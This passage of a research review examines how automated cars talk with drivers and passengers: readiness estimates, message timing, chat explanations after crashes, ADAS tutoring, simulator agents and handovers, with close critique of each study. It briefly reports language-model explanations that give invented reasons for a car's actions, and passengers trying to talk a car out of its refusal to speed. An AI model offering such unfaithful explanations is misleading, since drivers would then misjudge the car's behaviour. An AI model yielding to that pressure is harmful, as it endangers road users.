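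In Feng's example, a car asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may just be cooperating or feeling confident in the car. Looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car are different things, and drivers regain them at different speeds. If a driver correctly answers a question about a motorcycle, that is good evidence that they know about it, but weak evidence that they could safely take the wheel.

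Feng recommends testing such estimates against separate measures of understanding and against how people drive afterwards. The tests should include new styles of dialogue as well as new drivers, because an estimate that works when the car only observes may fail once the car starts asking questions. The average error rate is not enough to judge an estimate, because repeating something the driver knows is annoying, but wrongly deciding that the driver is ready could cause a crash.

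### Choosing when to speak

Luo and colleagues' system stays silent while the car drives steadily, announces ordinary manoeuvres such as turns, and adds a reason when the car does something sudden or urgent. It follows this rule regardless of what the driver knows.

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested a selective policy that also takes account of what the person is doing. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, sat in the front passenger seat of a Level 4 car in virtual reality. Most had never ridden in an automated car. They watched the road, did a phone task with regular pauses, or watched a video on the phone. On some rides, the car gave a one-way spoken message as soon as anything happened. On the others, it followed the selective policy and either spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing.

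Participants rated each event from 1 to 7. Each pair of ratings below gives the constant messages first and the selective policy second:

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.7 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.4 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Immediate | 6.1 / 6.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
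| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Delayed | 4.2 / 5.2 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.1 / 5.0 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.7 / 5.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Overall, participants found the selective policy more appropriate (5.1 against 4.5) and much less interrupting (2.1 against 3.7). Delaying messages was the clearest success, as it made them more appropriate without making them significantly less useful. But even when participants could see the pedestrian for themselves, they rated the communication as much less useful, and no more appropriate, if the car gave no message.

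Average trust was about 5.0 under both policies, but participants differed. Those who already trusted automated cars tended to trust the selective policy more than the constant messages, while those who didn't tended to prefer the messages (*r* = 0.72). One participant wanted a message about the emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". A small symbol on the display might provide that reassurance without interrupting anyone.

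Participants' pupils also widened more when the car said nothing about the pedestrian and the roadworks. The participants may have been paying closer attention or feeling uneasy, and a system that used pupil size to decide when to speak could easily mistake one for the other.

Hamid and colleagues chose the response to each event in advance, so no program had to work out what the passenger was doing. The study therefore shows how people rate good timing but did not test whether a car can achieve it. The results also apply only to passengers. Silence about a visible hazard is riskier for a Level 2 driver, who has to supervise the car.

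### Taking in what the driver says

A system that asks the driver questions must be able to use the answers. Feng distinguishes between a preference (what a person wants), agreement to a particular request, and readiness to drive. Liking brisk driving does not mean that a driver has agreed to take over, and a driver who agrees may still be unable to do so. Statements of fact and objections differ from all three because they can be true or false.

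*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that takes requests from its passenger. A language model turns each request into one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and asks the passenger to confirm it. A second language model compares what the car is doing with what the passenger asked for. If the car goes against the request for a safety reason, a third model explains why in one or two sentences. A passenger who has asked for faster driving might hear that the car is slowing down for a traffic light, but would hear nothing when it speeds up.

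This rule limits explanations to moments when the passenger is likely to want one. It would not help a Level 2 driver who is puzzled by sudden braking but has made no request. Braoui and colleagues tested the rule without participants and judged the explanations themselves, so its effect on understanding and trust is unknown.

The first language model interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly, but mistook a request to stop for a request for a more comfortable ride. The passenger could correct this when the system asked for confirmation, but if the question and answer last four seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres in that time. It would be better to start slowing down immediately and ask afterwards. Once the passenger confirms, however, the simulated taxi may stop too readily, because its training rewards stopping regardless of traffic. On a motorway, the car should look for a safe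 place to stop.

Like those that GPT-4 wrote for Luo and colleagues, the explanations also may not give the real reason for the car's behavior. A neural network controls the taxi's speed, and the language model picks the most safety-relevant thing nearby as the reason. In one example, the explanation was that the taxi was accelerating to merge smoothly with traffic. This is unlikely to have been the reason, because the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the taxi could not change lanes.

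When a driver offers information, the system has to weigh the benefit of acting on it if it is true against the harm if it is false. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is right, *B* the benefit, and *H* the harm. Acting on the information is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose the driver reports that the left lane is closed ahead. Acting on this report wastes a minute behind the lorry if it is false (*H* = 1), but avoids having to squeeze back in later if it is true (*B* = 3). The car should act on it if the driver is right more than 25% of the time. Suppose instead that the driver says a pedestrian is not going to cross. Acting on this saves a few seconds if it is true (*B* = 1), but the car may hit someone if it is false (*H* = 1,000,000). The driver would have to be right more than 99.9999% of the time, which is more reliable than any driver is.

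The values are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact figures. The same reasoning suggests how to handle other things a driver might say:

| The driver says | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| "Leave a bigger gap." | Accept, unless the traffic makes it unsafe |
| "The left lane is closed ahead." | Accept for now and look for signs of the closure |
| "That pedestrian isn't going to cross." | Keep yielding until its own sensors confirm this |
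| "You could have overtaken." | Find out what the driver saw and replay the scene |
| "Go faster than the speed limit." | Refuse, give the reason and offer the fastest legal option |
| "Brake, there's something in the road!" | Slow down as far as the traffic behind allows, and check |

These rules apply to what the driver says, and a Level 2 driver can still take over with the pedals or steering wheel at any time. While the car waits for an answer, it needs a plan that stays safe if the driver never replies. For example, while waiting for permission to overtake, it should stay behind the lorry rather than drift towards the next lane.

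Nobody seems to have tested how a car should respond when the driver wrongly corrects it. Suppose the driver insists that the left lane is empty when a motorcycle is in the blind spot. The car should stay in its lane and give evidence that the driver can check, such as "It's just behind your left shoulder," rather than repeat "There is a motorcycle." If only one sensor has detected the motorcycle, the car should tell the driver that the detection is uncertain and stay in its lane until it has more data. It should also save the recording for the engineers, because the driver may be right.

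A passenger might persuade a language model by repeating a claim, even though repetition doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Feng cites a study in which passengers rated an automated car favourably but also tried to get around its refusal to speed. The language model that conducts the conversation should therefore not have final control over the driving. In Braoui and colleagues' system, the model can pass on only three possible instructions, and the fast and comfortable driving modes both penalize running a red light, however the passenger words the request.

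Feng warns that a car with a long memory may rely on outdated information about its driver. Information about the road can also become outdated, so a report of a closed lane should apply only to that stretch of road, and the car should discard it as soon as its cameras detect traffic using the lane.

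## Experiments on whether asking questions improves understanding

People have many questions for an automated car after a crash or near-crash, but the answers may not help them understand what happened. In their second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether the answers help. The study seems to be the closest anyone has come to a controlled comparison of one-way and question-and-answer explanations of a car's behaviour.

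### A car that answers for its crashes

Molaei and colleagues brought 83 licensed US drivers into their lab in 2023, about 60% of them aged 51 or older. Participants again played passengers and watched six short videos, but this time every video showed a crash or a near-crash. The software assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The "no explanation" group only watched the videos.
- The "text" group also read a fixed description of each event, which the researchers had adapted from experts' notes and written as if the car were speaking.
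- The "questions" group could type questions to the car. A language model answered them, using the same notes.
- The "text plus questions" group read the description and could then ask questions.

The text was a one-way explanation and the chat a question-and-answer one.

After each video and any explanation, participants answered 21 multiple-choice questions about the event. The questions covered topics such as the weather, the type of road, how the car had tried to avoid a collision and who was at fault.

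| Group | Median quiz score | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56.74% | – |
| Questions | 58.33% | No significant difference (*p* = 0.47) |
| Text | 65.07% | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
| Text plus questions | 65.07% | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |

Across the 126 quiz questions on the six videos, the text added about ten correct answers and the chat about two. The text group scored significantly higher than the questions group (*p* < 0.001). But people who could both read the text and ask questions did not score significantly higher than those who only read the text (*p* = 0.47).

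Molaei and colleagues report that last result in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, where they write only that interactive explanations improved comprehension compared with just observing the car. This is true of the group that had both the text and the conversation, but anyone who reads only the abstract will probably attribute the gain to the conversation, although the text produced it on its own.

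### Why the answers made so little difference

Participants asked a median of three questions per video. In the questions group, only 42% of these were about what was happening in the scene, or little more than one per video to prepare for a 21-question quiz. People got 57% of the quiz right without help, so if each answer about the scene settled one quiz question, they would already have known more than half of those answers. The chat would then have raised scores by less than 3 percentage points, even if everyone had understood and remembered every answer. The actual difference was 1.6 points.

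In the group that also had the text, the share of questions about the scene was even lower, at 29%. These people already had the facts and could ask about broader issues. One participant, for example, asked whether the car accounted for other weather, such as snow.

Molaei and colleagues suggest that the questions group did not inquire thoroughly enough. People cannot easily ask about something they have not noticed. In one near-crash in the dataset, the driver turns into a car park and brakes late for a pedestrian, who backs away and falls. A passenger who missed the fall would not think to ask about it.

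That can't be the whole explanation, because participants took the quiz after every video and knew roughly what it would cover from the second video onwards. They could have asked the car the quiz questions, but they mostly asked about other things. The researchers did not reward them for asking, and they probably asked about whatever interested them. This makes the result more realistic, since a passenger in a real car isn't preparing for a quiz either.

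People also seem to have learned less from the answers than they could have. Two researchers checked the chat and judged 95% of the answers about the scene to be accurate. But people in the questions group got 60.2% of the quiz questions related to what they had asked right, hardly better than their score on the whole quiz. The group that also had the text got 81.6% of such questions right. People may have asked about the things that confused them most, in which case 60% could still be an improvement. Or they may have misread the answers or soon forgotten them, which the chat could not detect because it only answered questions.

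Reading the text did not guarantee understanding either. People who had just read it got about a third of the quiz questions wrong, even though it contained almost everything the quiz asked about.

Answers about anything other than the scene were much less reliable. Only 60.6% were accurate in the questions group, and 48.2% in the group that also had the text. The language model was a 2022 version of GPT-3, and a current model would answer general questions about automated cars far better. That would probably not have changed the main result much, because the answers that mattered for the quiz were already 95% accurate. The researchers had also told the model to reply that it didn't know when the notes did not cover a question, so a better model that followed this instruction might have given that reply more often instead of explaining more.

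At the end, participants took a 26-question test of AI literacy, meaning here general knowledge of how automated cars work. The median score was 68 in the text-plus-questions group and 64 in each of the other three groups. The overall difference (*p* = 0.052) and the comparison between text plus questions and no explanation (*p* = 0.085) both narrowly missed significance. Molaei and colleagues think the text-plus-questions group learned more because they were free to ask general questions. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because most of the answers to those questions were inaccurate. The questions-only group also got more accurate general answers but scored no higher than people who got no answers.

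In the literacy test, every participant wrongly denied that an automated car can recognize a vehicle stopped in front of it. Their belief was reasonable after watching six videos of crashes and near-crashes. The study itself may have led them to it, and neither the text nor the chat corrected it.

### Problems with the comparison

The quiz favoured people who were given the text, because the researchers based both the quiz and the text on the same notes. The text supplied the answers directly, while people in the questions group had to ask for them one at a time. The overlap also made it hard for questions to add anything to the text. For example, if someone asked how rain affects the car's sensors and understood the reply, they got no credit for it in the quiz on that video.

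The quiz was also a narrow test of understanding. None of its 21 questions asked why the car had acted as it did, although a few asked what might have influenced it, and none asked what the car would do in another situation. The quiz therefore measured how well people remembered an event, which is closer to situation awareness than to a mental model of the car.

The explanations also could not have improved such a mental model much, because the footage again showed human drivers. When one participant asked why the car had got so close to the vehicle ahead, the reply was that its "attention was focused on communication", presumably because the person driving was on the phone. Someone who believed this answer would have learned something false about automated cars.

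The groups were also small. The researchers calculated that they needed 76 people, 19 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect. They recruited 83, but their tests have 70 degrees of freedom, which with four groups means they analysed only 74. They do not explain what happened to the other nine. The reported standard errors imply that 16 people got no explanation, 17 got text, 18 got questions and 23 got both. If adding questions to the text had a benefit of half a standard deviation, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

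The researchers compared people's ranks rather than their raw scores. Adding questions to the text moved people up by about 6 places out of 74, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 4 places to a rise of 17. The text moved them up 27 places, so the chance to ask questions could have helped not at all or more than half as much as the text. The study is good evidence that people should not have to rely on their own questions to find out what happened, but weak evidence that questions add nothing.

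All of this applies to passengers with time to type, not to Level 2 drivers.

### Teaching drivers by conversation

Before anything puzzling happens, a driver can also use a conversation to learn what the car's assistance systems do. *Adasa* (2020) describes a prototype, built into a production car, that answered drivers' free-form questions about these systems. It had access to the vehicle's signals, so its answers could draw on what the car was doing as well as on the manual.

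*Teaching Drivers about ADAS using Spoken Dialogue* (Rukonić, Pungu Mwange and Kieffer, 2022) describes a study in which a voice assistant taught people about two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) while they used them in a driving simulator. The systems were lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Two hidden researchers chose what the assistant said, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The assistant answered questions and also volunteered advice and warnings, so it combined question-and-answer with one-way explanation.

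Rukonić and colleagues ran four rounds with six drivers each, and revised the assistant after each round. The drivers' job was much the same as that of Level 2 drivers. In the first round, for example, the car did not detect a container on the road and would hit it unless the driver steered away.

In the first round, drivers scored 53% on a knowledge quiz after driving without the assistant and 57% after driving with it, a difference of about half a question. In the second round, they had the assistant on both drives, and their scores rose from 62% to 74%. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the assistant, because there were so few participants and no group that learned from a text or simply practised.

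The fourth round was less encouraging. The drivers, who were new to these systems, rated how far they agreed with 14 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. One false statement was that the car would stop safely if the driver ignored a takeover request. The published results work out as follows:

| Average agreement (1 to 6) | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| After the first drive | 4.0 | 4.1 |
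| After the second drive | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Two weeks later | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Drivers agreed slightly more with the false statements than with the true ones, which suggests they had little knowledge to begin with. Rukonić and colleagues nevertheless conclude that drivers retained their knowledge well over the two weeks.

Rukonić and colleagues acknowledge that most participants did not build an accurate understanding of the systems. Half had trouble working out what to ask, even though they had received instructions. One called the assistant useful but added that "we have to know what kind of information we can ask". In the third round, all six drivers said they hadn't realized they were supposed to start the conversation. The researchers then gave drivers in the fourth round a list of tasks to complete with the assistant. The list got them to talk more, but the ratings suggest it did not teach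 them much.

Some drivers were also sure of things that weren't true. The simulator's steering wheel did not turn by itself in bends, so some concluded that lane keeping was off or could not handle bends, and kept steering. They had no reason to ask about a system they thought wasn't working. In the first round, drivers rated the car highly for being easy to understand but got almost half the quiz wrong, so a questionnaire about how well they understood it would have been misleading.

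Chatbot tutors have done better. In *Transforming Driver Education*, Murtaza, Cheng and colleagues (2024) taught 86 licensed drivers to operate an automated car in a simulator. One group watched a ten-minute video and had 15 minutes with a printed manual. The other had 15 minutes to question ChatGPT, which the researchers had restricted to the contents of the same manual. Everyone then drove the simulator and had to switch on functions when a recorded voice told them to.

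| Function | Switched on correctly: ChatGPT / video and manual | Median response time: ChatGPT / video and manual |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 92% / 71% | 3.6 s / 4.7 s |
| Collision avoidance | 95% / 73% | 3.2 s / 4.4 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 80% / 58% | 4.9 s / 7.0 s |

All these differences were significant. However, the ChatGPT group trained on the simulator's own screen, so they could probably see the buttons while learning where they were. In addition, the test measured whether participants pressed the right button, which someone can do without knowing when the function is likely to fail.

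The researchers told this tutor to follow an explanation with a question such as "Do you understand how to use this function?" and to offer to explain again. This is a weak way to monitor understanding, because users can easily just say yes. Nobody used the tutor without the question, so the study can't show whether the question helped.

In *The impact of LLM chatbots on learning outcomes* (Murtaza, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 54 people aged 18 to 24 had 15 minutes to learn about three driver assistance functions, either by reading a printed manual of about 1,050 words or by asking ChatGPT questions about it. The ChatGPT group averaged 85% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 74% for the manual group, and found the learning less demanding.

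Here, unlike in Molaei and colleagues' study, people learned more by asking questions than by reading a fixed text. One possible reason is that these learners knew what they had to find out. The researchers had told both groups to learn each function's common name, its purpose, the speeds at which it works and what its buttons do. They also told the ChatGPT group to begin by asking for a list of the functions. Each person in that group asked roughly six questions and received replies averaging 80 words, so they read about 480 words matched to the task, less than half the length of the manual. Molaei and colleagues' participants had no list of things to learn, and their fixed text was a short account of an event they had just seen.

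The researchers also asked ChatGPT to simplify the manual's technical language, so a printed version in the same simple words might have worked as well. The advantage may also shrink with better manuals, or grow with real ones, which run to hundreds of pages. Knowing whether either method changes how people drive would be more useful. In two experiments on driver training, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) tested participants' knowledge before and after the lessons, then had them drive a simulator with similar assistance features and measured their decisions.

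### What a system that asks questions might repair

In most of these studies, people had to discover their own misunderstandings. If the car also asked questions, it could help find them. After the near-crash in the car park, it might ask the passenger what had made it brake. Someone who answers "the car in front" has missed the pedestrian, so the car can explain the pedestrian's role and leave out the weather and the type of road. In the simulator, a system could have detected that a driver was still steering through bends with lane keeping on, and asked whether they knew it was working. The car could also ask a question a few minutes after an explanation to check whether the person remembered it.

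Research outside driving offers some evidence for guiding people instead of waiting for their questions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compares a baseline with two conversational systems that helped people interpret explanations of an AI model. People often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Both systems improved comprehension, and the one the paper is named after improved it more. The size of the benefit depended on whether the explanation could answer the question or people had to recognize that it could not. Recognizing what an explanation can't answer would matter in a car too. A driver who hears "Slowing for the vehicle ahead" may conclude that the car would also slow for a container on the road, which the message does not imply.

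Fichtel and colleagues found that a chatbot that asked more questions did not improve comprehension, so asking questions is not enough by itself. Molaei and colleagues' study can't show whether a better system would improve comprehension in a car, because the car did not ask passengers anything or adapt to what they had understood in any of the four groups. A fair comparison would need a group whose car did both, and another group who read the text and answered the same fixed questions, with no change to the explanation afterwards. The second group is needed because answering questions can help people learn even if nobody uses the answers.

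## Simulator experiments with agents that answer or converse

A Level 3 driver may have to take over at any moment, so there is less time for questions than in a driving lesson or after a video. Researchers at Virginia Tech have run several simulator experiments on how these drivers respond to a talking agent. One agent gave more detail on request, while others only sounded conversational. Newer agents based on large language models can hold a real conversation, but researchers have mostly used them for purposes other than explaining the car's decisions.

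### An agent that waits to be asked

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon compared a one-way explanation with an on-demand one. Thirty licensed drivers (average age 25) each took two seven-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car. A humanoid robot announced events on the road and, four times per drive, asked the driver to take over, for example because of fog or roadworks.

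On the first drive, the robot said what was happening or what the driver should do, and immediately explained why. On the second, a different robot left out the reason and waited. If the driver said "more information", it gave another piece, up to twice per event. Drivers could not choose what to ask about, so this was not a question-and-answer explanation.

The robots gave half the drivers only true information, but a third of the information they gave the other half was false. Drivers could refuse a takeover request. If they did, the car avoided the obstacle by itself, because the researchers wanted to spare people a simulated crash.

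The form of explanation made no detectable difference to takeover time (*p* = 0.91) or to rated trust (*p* = 0.71). The accuracy of the information did affect takeover time. Drivers who heard only true information took control an average of 1.5 seconds after the words "please take over", compared with 2.5 seconds for those who heard some false information. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the second group spent the extra time checking the road for themselves.

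Two seconds is barely enough time to hear an explanation, let alone ask for one first, so most drivers probably took over before the form of explanation could make much difference. The delay among drivers who heard false information may therefore come largely from doubts they had formed earlier in the drive.

Many drivers also rarely or never asked for more information. Nine of the 30 never did, so for them the on-demand explanation was just a shorter one-way message. Only three asked at more than four events.

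Eighteen drivers preferred to hear everything at once and 12 preferred the agent that waited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who preferred the full message said it saved time and gave them confidence. Those who preferred the waiting agent found it concise and liked the sense of control. Drivers also felt they understood better how to interact with the waiting agent, but reported that it took more effort to use. Some thought that having to ask during a takeover could be dangerous.

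### Were the refusals a sign of calibrated trust?

The study's main claim about trust concerns how often drivers complied with takeover requests. They did so 231 times out of 240, so the claim depends on nine refusals. The published test results fit only one breakdown of the nine:

| Information from the robot | Refusals with "what" and "why" at once | Refusals with "what", then waiting |
|---|---|---|
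| All true | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| One-third false | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

With the full explanation, compliance did not differ significantly between drivers who had heard false information and those who had not (*p* = 0.63). With the waiting agent, drivers who had heard false information complied less (*p* = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanation led drivers to trust an unreliable agent as much as a reliable one. If so, a stated reason can make an unreliable agent persuasive, and a shorter message may help drivers calibrate their trust. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people identified targets with a computer's help. Participants performed best when a reliable computer gave them more information, and worst when an unreliable one did.

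But drivers may have refused simply because they knew too little to judge the request. Taylor and colleagues suggest that, without an explanation, drivers struggled to understand the system and so questioned whether they needed to take over. A driver who sees a clear road and hears only "please take over" from a robot that has been wrong before may well ignore it, which would be a mistake if there were fog around the next bend.

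Telling these readings apart would require some unnecessary takeover requests, to see whether drivers refused them more often than justified ones. In this experiment, the car requested a takeover when it reached its limits, and the falsehoods seem to have concerned details of the scene, so taking over was apparently always the right response.

Compliance is also an ambiguous measure of trust, because a driver who takes over on request trusts the warning but may be acting out of distrust of the car. Taylor and colleagues cite an online study in which unreliable automation made people more willing to take over.

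The order of the drives could also explain the results. The waiting agent always came second, because the researchers wanted drivers to know what information they could ask for. By then, half the drivers had listened to false statements for a whole drive, and the others had learned that the agent was dependable. That experience alone could account for one more refusal in the first group and two fewer in the second.

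The difference between the groups may be due to chance. With the waiting agent, four of the 15 drivers in one group refused once, and none of the 15 in the other refused. The researchers' test uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few refusals, and an exact calculation gives *p* = 0.10.

The driving data add a little support for the idea that explanations can create false confidence. Among drivers who heard some false information, the average top speed after a takeover was about 90 km/h with the full explanation and 85 km/h with the waiting agent. But the two forms did not differ significantly on any other measure of speed or steering.

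The trust questionnaire was also inconclusive. Drivers who heard false information did not rate their trust significantly lower than the others (*p* = 0.17), but with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The drivers who heard false information had noticed at least some of the errors, since they rated the system's accuracy at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the other group.

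### A friendly tone is not a dialogue

Drivers tend to like an agent that talks like a person. In *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 24 drivers aged 19 to 33 each took four drives in a Level 3 simulator. The agent was either a voice or a robot, and it spoke in either an informative or a conversational style. At a traffic light, for example, the informative agent said "Red light ahead" and the conversational one said "We are waiting for the signal to turn green." Both styles were scripted, and drivers could not reply.

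Seventeen of the 24 drivers ranked a conversational agent first. They described the conversational voice as friendly and less distracting. Some found the informative style impolite, and one compared it to an annoying "backseat driver".

The takeover requests had the same wording in both styles and gave drivers 4.5 seconds' notice. Drivers took over in an average of 1.4 to 1.5 seconds with every agent, but takeover quality seemed to improve with the conversational style. At roadworks, drivers' lane position varied less, and those with a voice-only agent also drove more slowly. In the other takeovers, the car's peak sideways acceleration was lower. The researchers suggest that curt announcements irritated people, who then drove more aggressively.

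These results need some caution. The roadworks required a lane change, which makes lane position vary even when someone drives well. The paper's methods section therefore excludes roadworks from this measure, but its results include them. The paper also reports the same test statistic for lane position at the roadworks and sideways acceleration elsewhere, so one may be a copying error.

Drivers had worse situation awareness with the conversational style. The researchers paused each drive twice to ask about the scene, and drivers answered fewer questions correctly after conversational messages. Wang, Lee and colleagues suspect that drivers felt comfortable and relied on the agent to watch the road. The wording may also have contributed, because "Red light ahead" tells drivers about something on the road, while the conversational version describes what the car is doing.

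Speech style did not significantly affect rated trust. The robots raised it even though they gave the same information as the voices. This increase was not calibrated to how well the car drives, because it depended on whether the speaker had a body.

None of this is evidence for or against co-construction, because tone is only how a message sounds. "We're just hanging back behind this lorry for now" is friendly but still one-way. A co-constructed explanation can be curt. The system might ask "Anything on your left?", and the driver's answer would determine what it explains. If the driver says "No", it might reply "Motorcycle, blind spot."

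### Longer messages and slower steering

Wang, who also led the 2022 experiment, later tested how much an agent should tell people while they are driving. The 39 participants, aged 19 to 30, alternated between automated and manual driving in a simulated Level 3 car. During automated driving, the agent always interpreted the situation and forecast what would happen. During manual driving, it gave an interpretation ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), a forecast ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet") or both. These one-way messages began eight seconds before the hazard.

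| Average response time (seconds) | Interpretation and forecast | Interpretation only | Forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to steer around a hazard | 6.15 | 4.89 | 4.67 |
| Starting to brake for a hazard | 5.18 | 4.93 | 4.39 |
| Taking over on request | 7.39 | 7.35 | 7.44 |

The only significant difference in the table is that drivers steered later with the full message than with the forecast alone. The takeover times are weak evidence about explanations, because the agents differed only in what they told people who were already driving. The takeover requests also gave 12 seconds' notice, so drivers did not need to hurry.

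The full message in the example has 14 words and the forecast has 8, so the full message takes over two seconds longer to say at an ordinary speaking pace. Drivers may have listened to the end before steering. Wang doubts that length was the reason, because braking times did not differ significantly. However, braking was also slowest with the full message.

The evidence for a delay is weaker than it looks in the dissertation. The printed *p*-value for the overall effect on steering time is 0.006, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.017, and steering time was one of 14 driving measures. Steering later was also not clearly less safe, since nobody crashed and neither speed nor lane keeping differed significantly.

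Drivers still preferred to hear more. Twenty-one ranked the agent that gave full messages first, 14 chose the one that only interpreted the scene, and 4 chose the one that only made forecasts. Drivers also reported more trust right after an event if they had heard the full message. By the end of the drive, however, average trust was almost identical for the three agents, at 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5. A study's conclusion about how explanations affect trust can therefore depend on when trust is measured.

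### Agents that can hold a conversation

A language model can respond to whatever the driver says, unlike the scripted agents in these experiments. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) reports a simulator study of 40 drivers, who drove with no agent, with a scripted agent and with a ChatGPT-based agent that could hold a conversation over many turns. They drove more stably on several measures with the ChatGPT agent. They also preferred it to the scripted agent and rated it higher on competence and affective trust, which is trust based on feelings towards the agent.

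The drivers asked the agent for driving help and entertainment, and sometimes treated it like a person. Any of these interactions might have kept them attentive, so their steadier driving is not evidence that they understood the car better. No simulator study from 2026 seems to have tested whether a language model that answers questions about the car's decisions helps drivers in a later takeover.

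### Talking to stay awake

Besides explaining the car's decisions, conversation may help a Level 3 driver by countering passive fatigue, the sleepiness and loss of vigilance that come from having too little to do. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, using short conversations in a real Level 3 prototype on a closed track. They presented the results at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026.

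Forty people each spent almost an hour in the car, with a safety driver beside them. During the first half-hour, they watched videos and responded to three takeover requests. Then they had nothing to do for seven identical three-minute laps. On the sixth lap, a GPT-4 agent talked to 25 of them for two minutes, while the other 15 rode in silence. The agent asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife, and its instructions were to remind them that the road was the priority.

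Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh. Across both groups, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.3 between the first two ratings. It then fell significantly in the group that talked to the agent, and that group ended up less sleepy than the silent group (*p* = 0.028). In the videos, people looked around more and fidgeted less during and after the conversation, though some still yawned or blinked slowly. In interviews, nearly everyone said the agent helped wake people up.

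The last sleepiness rating came only about a minute after the conversation ended, so the effect may have been brief. Because the comparison group had no stimulation, a quiz or a chat with a passenger might have worked just as well. Cockram and colleagues cite a simulator study in which a co-driver and a trivia game each delayed fatigue. All participants received a takeover request on the last lap, but the researchers did not analyse how well the participants handled it.

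In a Wizard of Oz study by Mahajan and others, a voice agent spoke to Level 3 drivers every three minutes during a half-hour simulated drive, with hazard alerts, reminders and general conversation. With the agent, drivers were less sleepy and had no microsleeps. Cockram and colleagues report that a follow-up found drivers 39% more likely to take over successfully with the agent. The follow-up modelled takeover time, so the figure probably describes how quickly drivers took over rather than how many succeeded.

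From the interviews and their other observations, Cockram and colleagues derived three user profiles:

- Safety-first users want brief conversation about the road and nothing else.
- Entertainment-seekers want games, music or a change of subject.
- Socially oriented users want company and some warmth.

The researchers acknowledge that people can fit more than one profile and that what they wanted changed during the drive. Some of the opinions came from the silent group, who had tried the agent only in a demonstration after the drive. The profiles may help a designer choose a style of conversation that drivers won't switch off, but the designer can't use them to decide what a driver needs to know, since a driver who would rather play a word game still has to find out about the motorcycle.

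A conversation may make drivers more alert without improving their understanding. The agent on the test track asked people what they could see, which resembles monitoring, but the purpose was to get them to look around. It communicated only by voice, so it presumably could not see the road to check their answers, and it did not explain the car's decisions. After talking with such an agent, a driver behind the lorry may be wide awake and still wrongly believe that the left lane is free.

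Researchers could separate the effects of alertness and understanding by comparing a conversation about the car's decisions with an equally long and lively one about something else. If both led to equally good takeovers, alertness would be the more likely reason. Better predictions of the car's behaviour after the conversation about its decisions would suggest that drivers understood it better.

Conversation can also distract drivers who are already alert. Several participants were watching the road closely because they did not trust the car, and they found the agent more distracting than helpful. Another participant touched the steering wheel when the agent first spoke, then relaxed on realizing that it was not a takeover request. Mistaking a real takeover request for conversation would be worse, so a car that converses with its driver should use an unmistakably different signal for takeovers.

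## Dialogues in which the driver must answer, repeat or help decide

In some designs, the car might ask the driver what is in the left lane, have the driver repeat a warning, or leave the driver to judge whether the road ahead is clear. To build an explanation jointly, the car has to check what the driver understands and the driver has to supply facts. Researchers have tested each of these, but none of the automated systems in their experiments seems to have adapted its explanation to what the driver had understood.

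### Two people, one car

Clark, Stanton and Revell (2019), in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, studied how people hand over control of a car to each other. They fitted a simulator with two steering wheels and two sets of pedals, and recruited 20 pairs of strangers. One person drove along a motorway, playing the automated car, while the other read a magazine, playing the driver who would have to take over. When a researcher tapped the person driving on the shoulder, the pair handed over control by talking, then swapped roles.

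The pairs first handed over however they liked. They then tried four set protocols, two of which used a checklist of hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action. After each protocol, participants rated their workload and how usable and acceptable they found it. At the end, they commented on all four:

| Protocol | What the driver taking over does | Safe | Unsafe | Inefficient | Frustrating |
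|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist read back | Repeats each item | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Checklist questions | Answers a question about each item | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Open questions | Asks whatever they want to know | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Countdown | Takes over within 60 seconds, with no information | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Participants found open questions and the countdown significantly less demanding and more usable than either checklist protocol. Open questions and the countdown did not differ significantly on any rating, but seven people called the countdown stressful in their comments. One admitted to not always checking everything because of the pressure to take over quickly, even though a minute is a long time for a handover.

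Open questions were popular partly because they let drivers skip information. Drivers covered about two kinds of information per handover, while the checklist had six. Clark, Stanton and Revell acknowledge that a driver may never hear essential information if nobody asks about it. They also did not measure situation awareness, so the comments about safety are only opinions.

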